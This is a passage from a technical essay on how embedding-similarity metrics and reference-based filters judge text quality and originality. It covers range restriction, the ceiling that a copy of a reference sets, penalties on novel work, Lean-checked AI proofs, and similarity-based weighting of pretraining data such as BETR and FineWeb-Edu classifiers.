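Later studies traced much of the failure to poor references. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate reference summaries and various models' summaries of 100 articles from each of two standard collections. On the BBC articles, the references averaged 0.37 out of 1 for faithfulness to the article, while GPT-3's summaries averaged 0.97. This is probably because each BBC reference is the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts that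 the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and the summarizer receives only the rest.

BERTScore agreed more closely with the ratings on qualities where the references themselves did well. On the BBC articles, its system-level Kendall's τ was −0.23 for faithfulness, where the references were worst, and 0.70 for coherence, where they averaged 4.1 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern for other metrics and for the CNN collection. They also commissioned new summaries from freelance writers, and raters judged the best model's summaries to be about as good as these. According to Oliva and colleagues, using the freelancers' summaries as references improved ROUGE's agreement with ratings of faithfulness.

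Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, replaced the references with summaries by one of two large language models and recalculated BERTScore's agreement with existing human ratings from three collections. For relevance, the average system-level Kendall's τ rose from 0.43 to 0.73 with one model's references and 0.74 with the other's. This means BERTScore ordered about 87% of pairs of systems as people did, up from about 71%. The gain for coherence was smaller, from 0.53 to between 0.58 and 0.59, and on the BBC articles agreement about coherence fell.

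Because these are quality ratings, the result is good evidence that closeness to a good reference can be a useful proxy for quality. It also shows that the reference doesn't have to be written by a person. But each correlation is based on fewer than twenty systems, so its exact value is uncertain. The result also doesn't show that BERTScore can rank two summaries of the same article.

### Why agreement weakens among good texts

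Even with good references, a metric can look better in validation than it will be in use. The reason is range restriction, the drop in a correlation when the texts differ less in quality. If *r* is the correlation over the full range and *u* is the ratio of the narrower spread in quality to the full spread (both as standard deviations), the new correlation is

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

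A metric's correlation with human judgement falls when the texts it scores are closer in quality. Suppose the metric's score is the sum of a part that rises steadily with quality and a random error. A correlation of 0.6 means that quality accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in the scores, and error accounts for the other 64%. If a developer scores only the better texts, and the standard deviation of their quality is half as large, the variance due to quality falls from 36 to 9 while the variance due to error stays at 64. Quality then accounts for 9/73, or 12%, of the variance, and the correlation is √0.12, or about 0.35.

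| Correlation over the full range | Three-quarters of the spread | Half the spread | A quarter of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, a fall in correlation from 0.6 to 0.35 lowers pairwise agreement from about 70% to 61%. The metric's errors are the same size as before, but they put more pairs in the wrong order because the texts in each pair are closer in quality.

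The formula assumes that the errors are equally large for good and bad texts, which may not be true. Still, the studies that Oliva and colleagues review suggest that metrics are less reliable among better texts. One found that metrics based on shared words could identify poor systems but had trouble separating medium-quality outputs from good ones. Another found that correlations were weaker among the best translation systems. A third found that different versions of ROUGE disagreed more with each other about highly rated summaries.

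A metric validated on a mixture of bad and good systems may therefore be adequate for rejecting bad text but not for choosing between two strong models. Only 88 of the 5,164 code-review comments received a grade of 4 or 5, too few to show how well embeddings would make that choice.

Range restriction can't by itself explain the result for GPT-3, because it shrinks a positive correlation towards zero but never makes it negative. A metric that consistently scores one system's style too highly can reverse a ranking, and averaging over more articles doesn't remove that error. A validation that can detect both problems needs candidate texts about as good as those the metric will later score, including some from systems that have not learned to imitate the references.

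## Why better or more original text can score lower

A metric that does well in validation can still rank an excellent text below a mediocre one, even if the references are faultless and the encoder is accurate. This is partly because the way the score is calculated means that no text can outscore a copy of a reference, and a change that improves a text can get the same score as one that spoils it.

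### Nothing outscores a copy

A copy of a reference has the same embedding as the reference, so under the maximum rule it scores 1, the highest possible cosine. For any candidate *x* and any reference *r*,

$$s_{\max}(x)\le 1=s_{\max}(r)$$

This inequality holds regardless of the candidate's quality. If the reference deserves 7 out of 10 and the candidate deserves 9, the candidate's similarity score is still at most 1, the score of an exact copy of the reference, and almost certainly lower because its wording differs. BERTScore has the same maximum, which a copy reaches because each of its tokens has a perfect match.

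A copy of even the worst reference gets a perfect score. Suppose a reference set has 100 articles whose quality ranges from 3 to 9. A copy of the worst article scores 1, while a new article of quality 8 scores less, even though it is better than most of the set. Adding references also gives perfect scores to copies of the added texts, whether they are good or bad.

Averaging over several neighbours changes the maximum score but doesn't remove it. If a program averages over the whole reference set, and every embedding has length 1, a candidate's score is the dot product of its embedding with the average reference embedding, *m*. The highest possible score is the length of *m*, which a candidate gets when its embedding points in the same direction as *m*. A copy of the best reference no longer gets the top score, but neither does a better text, because the references alone determine which direction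 scores highest.

### Why good and bad changes can tie

Any embedding of length 1 at an angle θ from a reference *r*, also of length 1, has the form

$$x=\cos\theta\,r+\sin\theta\,u$$

Here *u* is a unit vector perpendicular to *r* that gives the direction of the change. The cosine between *x* and *r* is cos θ for every *u*, so the score depends on how far a text has moved from the reference but not in which direction. If embeddings have 1,024 entries, *u* can point anywhere in a 1,023-dimensional space without affecting the score.

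Suppose two editors each revise the same article from the reference set. One replaces a rambling section with a clear table, and the other replaces it with an irrelevant anecdote. If each revision turns the embedding by 20°, both versions score 0.94 against the original. The unedited article scores 1, so it ranks above the improved version.

Measuring a candidate's cosine similarity to several references narrows down where it lies in the embedding space. But we can't tell from its position whether it is good unless the references have grades, as the essay grader's did.

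### Four candidates

Both limits appear in an invented example, where a program scores four candidates against a reference with a quality of 7 out of 10.

| Candidate | Quality | Similarity | Rank by quality | Rank by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 7 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| Weak paraphrase | 5 | 0.93 | 3 | 2 |
| Better, reorganised text | 9 | 0.78 | 1 | 3 |
| Off-topic text | 1 | 0.30 | 4 | 4 |

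When there are no ties, Spearman's ρ depends only on the differences *d* between each candidate's two ranks:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so their squares sum to 6. With four candidates, ρ is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Without the off-topic text, the squares still sum to 6, but with only three candidates ρ is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The Pearson correlation changes even more, from 0.75 to −0.67.

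All of the positive agreement comes from one obviously bad text. Without it, the correlation turns negative because the best text is further from the reference than the weak paraphrase is. Range restriction alone could not cause this. A validation set with many off-topic or garbled texts would make the metric look useful, even though it ranks the best of the remaining texts last.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. A cut-off of 0.5 rejects only the off-topic text and raises the average quality from 5.5 to 7. A cut-off of 0.85 also rejects the best text, and the average falls to 6. A developer who picks the highest-scoring text gets the copy, which has a quality of 7, instead of the best text, which has a quality of 9.

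### When similarity is a sound proxy

Let *d*(*x*) = 1 − *s*(*x*) be a candidate's distance from the reference, and write its quality as

$$q(x)=q_0-a\,d(x)+g(x)$$

The reference's quality is $q_0$, *a* is the quality a text typically loses per unit of distance, and *g*(*x*) is whatever distance doesn't account for, such as a clearer structure or a mistake. If *x* is closer to the reference than *y*, similarity puts the two in the right order when

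$$a\,[d(y)-d(x)]>g(y)-g(x)$$

In other words, the cost of the extra distance has to exceed any advantage that the more distant text has in other respects.

Suppose *a* is 8 in the example. The off-topic text is 0.70 further from the reference than the copy is, so it loses 5.6 points, and it has no other advantage. Similarity is therefore right to rank it below the copy. The better text is 0.15 further from the reference than the weak paraphrase is, so it loses 1.2 points, but it has an advantage of 5.2 points in other respects, which similarity misses when it ranks the paraphrase higher.

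Similarity is therefore a sound proxy for quality when the candidates differ a lot in their distance from the references and little in other respects. This is likely if many candidates are irrelevant or garbled, or if the references are better than nearly anything the system can write, because few departures from them will then be improvements. It is more likely if the task has only a few acceptable answers, because a distant answer is then usually wrong.

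A similarity metric can become less accurate even when the encoder and the references stay the same. If the candidates improve until some are better than the references, as the best machine translations were by 2024, more of their differences from the references are improvements, but the metric still penalizes them.

### Where original text lands

Original text can also score lower because it may have no close neighbours among the references. An article on a new subject has no reference on the same subject, and embeddings depend heavily on subject matter. A new method introduces unfamiliar terms. A new structure may change the opening, which can affect the embedding more than later passages do.

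Similarity scoring probably penalises unfamiliar subjects and wording more reliably than new conclusions. Cao's and Frias's experiments showed that reversing a sentence's meaning often changes its embedding very little, so an essay that argues against the accepted view in the usual vocabulary may still have an embedding close to those of the essays it contradicts.

Work that combines two fields shows how the penalty arises. Let *c* be the cosine between the embeddings of a typical text in one field and a typical text in the other. A text whose embedding lies halfway between them has a cosine with each of

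$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

If *c* is 0.2, the first article to combine the two fields scores 0.77. A routine article in either field might score 0.9 because it closely resembles an existing reference. Once the first combined article joins the reference set, an imitation of it can score close to 1.

Mathematics has a recent example of such a combination. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, which is known as the unit distance problem. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to his conjectured answer. According to OpenAI, the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. The science magazine Quanta called the result innovative and reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

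### A proof that needed no references

Some original work can be judged without comparing it to anything. The Unique Games Conjecture was among the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises it roughly as saying that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. If the conjecture is true, it is also hard to improve even slightly on a standard approximation method for many other optimisation problems.

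OpenAI released an AI-written proof on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts it among 372 results the company published that day. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs, including this one, came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof.

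Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets a test detect errors by reading only a small part of it. According to Moshkovitz, the new code comes from an elaborate recursive construction and is different from two known codes, the long code and the short code.

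None of this affected the check. Lean tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, whether the construction is standard or new. Lean can check only the theorem it is given, so people must also confirm that it is the theorem they meant, as Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. Neither check measures how closely the proof resembles earlier ones.

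Correctness is only one part of quality, though. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. Gasarch says that most or all of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked the language model Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. The second version is presumably more useful to a reader, but Lean doesn't measure that difference because both papers prove the same theorem. A comparison with well-written human papers might detect some of it.

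The original paper's similarity score is hard to predict and, high or low, would be no evidence about the proof. The paper's new construction could place it far from earlier work, but Moshkovitz also complained of "lots of name dropping of previous work", and shared names and terms tend to bring embeddings closer together.

Most writing cannot be checked by a program the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Readers have to judge the quality of an essay, a grant proposal or an encyclopedia article, and they too may have trouble with unfamiliar work.

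### Reviewers and unfamiliar work

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how novelty affects the scores of research proposals at a leading university. They randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Random assignment rules out the explanation that these proposals went to harsher reviewers, but not that some of them were weaker.

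*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined research articles from 2001. It counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had combined, with more credit for unlikely combinations. Highly novel articles tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected, and they were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. In the long run they were more likely to be in the top 1% most cited, but their citation counts also varied more, so they had a higher risk of failure too.

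Other evidence seems to point the opposite way, with reviewers approving of the papers they called novel. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) collected reviewers' novelty ratings from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They took 100 papers that reviewers agreed were high in technical novelty and 100 that they agreed were low, and did the same for empirical novelty. In the technical novelty sample, 93.5% of papers were either rated high and accepted or rated low and rejected. In the empirical novelty sample, the figure was 97%.

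Liu and Zhai argue that reviewers' ratings of technical novelty can't be separated from their opinion of a paper's overall quality. They tested RAG-Novelty, a language-model system that is supposed to compare a paper with earlier work. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, and this hardly changed when the system was given earlier work that matched a different paper. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. The system was probably responding to how good the paper seemed from its title and abstract, and reviewers may have done something similar. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring novelty from reference lists instead of asking anyone's opinion.

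If gatekeepers do undervalue novel work, a reference set of published articles or funded proposals will reflect that bias. Suppose 10% of the good submissions to a journal are highly novel, and that editors accept half of the conventional ones but only a quarter of the novel ones. The novel share of the published articles is then 2.5 / (2.5 + 45), or about 5%. A program that uses those articles as references has about half as many novel examples as it would under fair selection.

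Selecting references fairly would help only partly, because even a perfectly selected set cannot include what nobody has written yet. Novel texts usually differ from each other as well as from conventional ones, so adding ten original papers to the set may leave an eleventh with no closer neighbour than before.

### Rewarding distance instead

A developer who wants originality might reverse the score to reward distance from the references, as *LLM Review* did when it defined novelty as 1 minus the highest cosine similarity. The reversed score still doesn't show whether a text is better or worse than the references. In the example with four candidates, it ranks the off-topic text first, whereas the original score correctly ranked it last. Spearman's ρ between the reversed score and quality is −0.4 for all four texts and 0.5 without the off-topic one.

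Distance does at least detect copies well. Liu and Zhai tested novelty metrics by changing the earlier literature that each metric compared a paper with. For example, adding a copy of the paper to that literature should lower the paper's novelty score. They used 100 papers in each of ten areas of AI research. The table shows how often two embedding metrics moved in the right direction. The first uses the distance to the nearest earlier paper, which is essentially the maximum rule in reverse. The second uses the density of papers in the neighbourhood.

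| Change to the earlier literature | Score should | Nearest distance | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | Fall | 100% | 99% |
| Add a paraphrase of it | Fall | 99% | 97% |
| Spread a quarter of its claims over several papers | Fall | 66% | 53% |
| Use papers from a distant field instead | Rise | 100% | 99% |
| Remove the papers that it cites | Rise | 59% | 79% |

Both metrics are nearly perfect at detecting a copy or a paraphrase. They do much worse when a paper's ideas are spread across several earlier sources, because no single earlier paper resembles it closely. The second case matters more in practice, since few authors submit a paraphrase of somebody else's paper.

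Liu and Zhai also found 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty and named an earlier work. Adding that work to the literature lowered the paper's nearest-distance score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, the score stayed the same because some other paper was already closer. The named work was typically the eighth-nearest neighbour, and a metric that averaged over about 20 neighbours would have included it in over half of the cases.

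The age of the literature also affected the nearest-distance metric. Papers scored slightly higher on novelty when compared with work published after them (0.259 on average) than with the most recent work published before them (0.252). They should have scored lower against the later work, which is more likely to have absorbed their ideas. Liu and Zhai suggest that the language of a field drifts over time, so distance grows both forward and backward in time. The same drift would lower a candidate's similarity score merely because it is newer than its references.

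Distance from earlier work is somewhat related to how novel experts consider an idea. *Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with expert ratings of 93 research ideas. Distance according to SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific papers, had a Pearson correlation of 0.33 with the ratings, and two other encoders had correlations of 0.29 and 0.16. The paper's own method, which embeds an idea's problem, method and expected findings separately, reached 0.37. With only 93 ideas, the margin of error around 0.33 runs from about 0.14 to 0.50, so these results don't establish which method is best.

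A correlation of 0.33 means distance accounts for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Liu and colleagues defend results of this size by pointing out that the experts disagreed with each other. Two experts gave an idea the same score out of 10 only 20% of the time, and their scores differed by 1.8 points on average. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25.

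Their conclusion that 0.37 is close to the practical upper limit is too generous to the methods, which were compared with the average of several experts' scores. That average contains less random error than one expert's score. If each idea had three raters whose errors were independent, a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of about 0.7.

One of their cases shows how new wording can make a known idea score as novel when novelty is measured by distance. A proposal applied "probabilistic opinion pooling" to conflicting evidence in question answering. This is a classic statistical technique, usually called linear opinion pooling. Their system did not connect the two, and the closest match to the proposal's method was a 2015 paper on combining belief functions, with a cosine of 0.635. The system gave the idea 9.79 for novelty, while the experts, who recognised a known technique in a new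 setting, gave it 5.67.

### Distance and rated creativity

The evidence that distance measures originality is even weaker for fiction. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several metrics, including the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text consists of phrases that don't occur in a huge collection of web text. The index matches exact words instead of comparing embeddings, but it also gives higher scores to text that is further from existing writing. The paper reports an average score of 0.72 for human stories and 0.53 for machine-generated ones, a difference of about three standard deviations.

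This apparent success may not reflect creativity. Lu and colleagues labelled the human stories creative and the machine-generated stories uncreative because of who or what wrote them, so a metric could match the labels by distinguishing human from machine wording, whether or not it registered creativity. They had some grounds for these labels, since earlier research had found less varied plots and worse pacing in the machine-generated stories. Across all their tests, graduate students asked to pick the more creative of two examples agreed with the labels 73% of the time. The index was of almost no use on the other two tests, averaging 0.76 for unconventional solutions to practical problems and 0.75 for conventional ones, and 0.71 for both accepted and rejected research papers.

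*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five recent language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and originality, without knowing who had written them. The human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the machine-generated ones 3.27, a difference small enough to be chance.

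The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity and no more than 0.11 with any of the other ten qualities. If the index mainly separates human from machine wording, we would expect correlations this weak when readers find the two kinds of story about equally creative. Most of the correlations for the other six metrics were between −0.2 and 0.2. The highest was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and how elaborate a story seemed.

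Two limitations of the study probably weakened the correlations. Each story received only 2.2 ratings on average, so the ratings contain a lot of random error. The stories were also available in Italian, and 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers. Anyone who read a translation could not have noticed whether the English phrases were original. But these problems would have to be severe to reduce a strong correlation to 0.07.

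The study also does not directly test embedding distance from human references. Only the Creativity Index compares a story with other texts. The one metric that uses embeddings measures how much the sentences within a story differ from each other, so a story that keeps changing the subject would score well. That metric correlated negatively with rated creativity.

Tutone and colleagues also had a language model, Llama 3.3, rate the stories. It gave every machine-generated story 5 out of 5 for creativity, so these ratings could not distinguish the better ones from the worse.

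### Most unusual text is not good

There are still good reasons to penalise distance from the references. Published articles have usually been drafted and corrected, so an arbitrary change is more likely to introduce a fault than to remove one. Spam, nonsense and answers to the wrong question tend to be far from good references, and they are much more common than excellent unconventional writing. Readers may also somewhat prefer the familiar. In Tutone and colleagues' study, stories whose wording was less predictable to a language model were rated slightly less effective, with a correlation of −0.23.

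Suppose 2% of the texts that lie far from every reference are excellent and the rest are bad. A program that rejects all of them makes the right decision 98% of the time, and no one could call it a poor filter. Whether it is the right policy depends on what the mistakes cost. Let *p* be the share of distant texts that are excellent, *V* the benefit of keeping one of those, and *C* the cost of keeping a bad one. Keeping the distant texts pays on average if

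$$\frac{V}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With *p* at 0.02, the gain from an excellent text has to be more than 49 times the loss from a bad one. A shop that generates product descriptions has no reason to take that risk, because an inspired description sells only a little more than an ordinary one. In research the risk can be worthwhile, since one important result may matter more than hundreds of failures. Wang and colleagues' finding about the top 1% of articles suggests that such results are more common among novel work.

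A reliable check that takes little effort lets the developer go through the distant texts and discard the bad ones. If checking one text takes effort worth *K*, checking all the distant ones is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than *K*. Lean makes this possible for formal proofs. An essay needs an informed reader, whose time may be worth more than the essay.

*p* also depends on the system that writes the texts. Arbitrary changes to a good article nearly always harm it, but a capable model doesn't make arbitrary changes. If 30% of its distant texts are excellent, the threshold for *V*/*C* falls from 49 to about 2.3, even though the texts are as far from the references as before.

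## Weighting training documents by similarity to human writing

A developer can use similarity scores to discard training documents, or can keep them all and make those closer to human writing count more. Either way, the score becomes a weight, a number that multiplies a document's effect on training or sets how often the training program draws it.

### From a score to a weight

Instead of a hard cut-off, a developer can use soft weights, such as

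$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity score of document *i*, and τ is a positive constant called the temperature. The division makes the weights add up to 1.

If three documents score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and τ is 0.1, their weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The effective sample size measures how concentrated the weights are:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

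When the weights are equal, the effective number of documents is the actual number. Here it is 1.8, so the developer has three documents but trains on the equivalent of fewer than two.

| τ | Weights for scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.28 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 1.8 |
| 0.02 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 1.0 |

The temperature τ controls how much a difference in score changes a document's weight. Scoring 0.1 higher multiplies the weight by 1.1 if τ is 1, by 2.7 if τ is 0.1 and by 148 if τ is 0.02. The right value depends on the encoder. The translations that Zaikis and colleagues studied had cosine similarities mostly between 0.94 and 0.99, so with τ at 0.1, a translation at the top of that range would get only about 65% more weight than one at the bottom.

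Weighting can severely reduce the effective amount of data in a large collection. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the weighting raises the average score by σ²/τ and leaves an effective share of $e^{-(\sigma/\tau)^2}$ of the documents. With σ and τ both at 0.1, the average score rises by 0.1 and the effective share is 37%. Halving τ doubles the rise to 0.2 but cuts the effective share to 1.8%.

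These figures can understate how much weighting narrows the data, because the effective sample size doesn't account for similarity between documents. Ten equally weighted near-copies of one reference count as ten documents. Documents with unusual subjects or styles also lose most of their weight.

### Web pages that resemble test questions

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested a hard cut-off on web-scale data, with a method called BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking). Its references are example questions from benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models. The method has four steps:

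1. An encoder embeds more than 14,000 benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of the collection.
2. Each benchmark example ranks the sampled documents by similarity, and each document keeps the best rank that any example gave it.
3. A small, fast classifier learns to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest.
4. The classifier scores the whole collection, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of the text.

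To reach the top tenth of the sample, a document had to be among the closest 0.002% (about 200 out of 10 million) to at least one example. The top-ranked documents had cosines of only about 0.5, because web pages rarely look much like test questions.

Taking the best rank is a version of the maximum rule. When the researchers instead rewarded average closeness to many examples, the models' average accuracy on ten benchmarks fell from 62.2% to 58.2%. Merging all the examples into one average embedding gave 58.3%. The benchmarks cover subjects from science to everyday reasoning, so a page near their average may not be very useful for any of them.

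The researchers trained more than 500 models to estimate how much computation each selection method needs to reach a given accuracy. BETR needed 2.1 times less computation than DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, and 4.7 times less than no filtering. The gain over DCLM-Baseline was 1.8-fold on one web collection and 2.5-fold on another. Leaked test questions don't explain these gains. The references came from the benchmarks' training questions, and removing web text that overlapped with the tests changed accuracy by 0.2 points.

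Selecting pages for a narrow target made the models worse at other tasks. HellaSwag, one of the ten benchmarks, tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. Models trained on pages selected for HellaSwag alone scored 61.5% on it but only 28.7% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Models trained on pages selected for all ten benchmarks scored 59.9% on HellaSwag and 48.9% on MMLU.

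Even ten benchmarks were a narrow target. In a longer training run, a model trained on documents that BETR selected for those ten scored 66.5% on them, compared with 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other benchmarks, it scored 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline. When BETR targeted the 39 instead, the model matched DCLM-Baseline on both sets.

Larger models did better with milder filtering. The best share of the text to keep was about 3% for a training run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, 10% at around 10²² and 30% at 10²³. If *C* is the number of operations, the best percentage roughly follows

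$$F=4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

Ten times as much computation therefore raises the best share by a factor of about 1.8. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than the models in the study used. The best share also rose more gradually when a model of fixed size trained on more text. But the rise makes sense, since a large model can learn from varied and noisy text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. A large model also needs more text. Developers typically train large models on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a tenth of one of the collections was 630 billion.

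BETR works because its references are examples from the benchmarks on which the developer wants high scores. The researchers also tried conventional sources of good text as references and tested the resulting models on the same ten benchmarks.

| Pages selected for resemblance to | Average accuracy on the ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GitHub (computer code) | 52.3% |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9% |
| Nothing (no filter) | 56.0% |
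| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 56.3% |
| Reddit explanations and instruction-following examples | 60.2% |
| Mathematics exercises | 60.4% |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 60.9% |

Models trained on pages selected for their resemblance to Wikipedia did no better on the benchmarks than models trained on unselected pages. Selecting such pages might still help a model write encyclopedia articles, which the benchmarks don't test.

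### Removing noise without matching the references

Developers more often start with a set of documents they consider good and train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analysed a version that works on embeddings. If $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ are the probabilities of document *x* in the two sources, an ideal classifier gives it the score

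$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

This score rises with the ratio $p_{\text{good}}/p_{\text{web}}$, so a document scores high if it is common in the good set and rare on the web. Suppose the good set is 60% news reports and 40% tutorials, while the web is 60% news reports, 5% tutorials and 35% spam. The ratios are 1 for news, 8 for tutorials and 0 for spam. Weighting every web page by its ratio, a method known as importance sampling, reproduces the good set's mix of 60% news and 40% tutorials. Keeping only the top-scoring 5% of pages selects only tutorials and excludes the news that makes up most of the good set.

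The experiments showed a similar pattern. As Nait Saada and colleagues made the cut-off stricter, their models generally did better on a science benchmark. But for most of the good sets they tried, the models eventually got worse at predicting the good set's own text, and some ended up worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The losses came from the part of the good set that most resembled the web, while prediction kept improving on the tenth that least resembled it.

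The researchers conclude that the filter helps by removing noise, even though the remaining text doesn't resemble the good set. They also find that training on the filtered web text could beat training on the good set. Better benchmark results after filtering are therefore weak evidence that text is valuable because it resembles the chosen references.

### Whose writing the filters keep

The choice of references also affects whose writing a filter keeps. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The classifier compared web pages with Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. It used words and short phrases instead of embeddings, but its score also measured resemblance to a chosen set of texts.

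They applied it to 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers and compared the average scores of 968 schools. Scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held equal, one extra percentage point of score went with any of these:

- a doubling of local home values
- 17 percentage points more adults with degrees
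- 14 percentage points more urban residents

The effects add up, though. By these estimates, a school would score about 7 points higher if its area had homes worth four times as much, 30 percentage points more graduates and 50 percentage points more urban residents. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Differences in scores would be less troubling if they tracked some independent standard of quality. Gururangan and colleagues tried three:

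- **Factual reliability:** Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had no significant difference in scores.
- **Exam grades:** Scores for 12,100 English-language exam essays had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group.
- **Literary prizes:** Among works that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels, and lower even than a collection of self-published fiction.

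The results for exam essays suggest that the filter responded mainly to subject and genre. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found the same on a much larger scale in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Some filters scored the page's resemblance to a reference collection, while others used simple rules or checked that the page was in English.

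The reference-based filters behaved much like topic filters. Removing the 10% of pages that the GPT-3-style filter scored lowest eliminated 33% of pages by home inspectors, while keeping only the top 10% retained 38% of pages by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, although the relationship was weak.

Individuals scored higher than organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output. However, pages from Asia scored low on the language filters, partly because these filters misread names or penalised pages that mixed English with another language.

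Two of the filters used Wikipedia as their reference. One was a classifier, and the other measured how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia could predict the page. Their average scores for 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38, so the choice of references did not by itself determine which text scored well.

Since then, many developers have replaced the reference set with scores from a language model. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web text, a language model graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small encoder-based classifier learned to predict the grades. Developers who still use reference sets no longer fill them only with human writing. The positive examples for the filter in *MiniCPM4* (2025) include textbook-style material written by a language model.

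The newer filters still respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average grade rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average grades from two similar classifiers rose by more. With a cut-off of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages changed from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The FineWeb-Edu grades rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

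Some of the rise in grades after rewriting may be deserved, since a clearly organised page can teach more than a messy one with the same facts. But when people graded 100 of the documents by the same criteria, their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose grades changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

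### Bringing machine-generated text closer to human examples

Developers also train models on text written by other models, especially when human examples are scarce. Those who weight this text towards human examples usually do so because it differs from what the trained model will process in use. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, add the risk of model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on the output of other models. They also found that, on a set of financial news sentences, a classifier trained on more than 3,000 generated examples reached 77.4% accuracy, while one trained on a few hundred real examples reached 78.1%.

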